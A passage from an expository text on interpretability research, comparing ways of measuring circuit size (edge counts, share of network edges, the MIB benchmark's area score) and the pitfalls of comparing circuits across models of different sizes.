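Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of researcher time, including time to remove unnecessary nodes that the program had kept. They also used a circuit to predict a mistake, which can show that an explanation is useful in a way that an edge count can't. In a circuit that tracks whether one list is inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They expected a long list to weaken the signal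 and cause errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

The share of edges that these circuits leave out measures something different from the number they keep. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses nine of them. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the simplified circuit uses four. The bracket circuit is therefore sparser, leaving out 98.6 per cent of the edges compared with 78. But Gao and colleagues consider this sparser circuit harder to trace without examples of the task, because a researcher would have to find the right four edges among so many others.

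### Comparing models of different sizes

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits and measures a circuit's size as a share of the network's edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, describes the score as the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

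| Work | Main measure of circuit size | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Count of edges | How many connections there are to follow |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Counts after pruning, ratio for the pruning itself | How large the remaining graph is and how much the program removed |
| *MIB* | Share of edges | How small a part of the network can do the task |

Reporting a circuit's size as a share of the network's edges puts networks of different sizes on the same scale, which is convenient for a benchmark. But as with input graphs, the same share means more to read in a larger network. For example, 1 per cent is 300 edges in a network of 30,000 and 10,000 edges in a network of a million.

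The area also gives little weight to circuits short enough to read. On a linear scale from 0 to 100 per cent of the edges, circuits with less than 1 per cent take up only a hundredth of the range, so a method could be the best at finding circuits of 20 edges and barely improve its score. *MIB* found that methods that estimate each part's effect on the output, and methods that learn which parts to keep, did better than the others over the whole range. The ranking could be different for circuits small enough to read.

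A circuit's share of a network also depends on whether the total includes zero weights. Suppose a model has a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero. A nine-edge circuit is nine millionths of the nonzero weights, or nine billionths of all the weights. A similar issue arises when counting how many individual weights a person can understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) counts zeros as trivially interpretable, so 99.9 per cent of the weights in this example would qualify without being examined. More informatively, the paper finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable, far more than in ordinary models.

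Counts don't depend on the total, but they are comparable only if the units match. The quotation-mark circuit uses a few channels of one attention head, while some methods count a whole head as one node. A coarse circuit with five heads could therefore involve far more computation than a fine-grained one with 12 nodes. Comparing a small model with a large one requires the same units, the same tasks and the same required performance for each circuit.

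As with GNN explainers, comparing circuit sizes also requires using the same test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes to the test often changed faithfulness scores significantly, so the size of the smallest passing circuit may depend on the test.

Even when the units and tests match, larger models may do the same task in a more complicated way, and people will also want explanations of harder tasks. Gao and colleagues expect that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and suggest that researchers may need automated tools to make sense of them. Such a circuit could be a tiny share of the network and still have far more edges than a person could follow.
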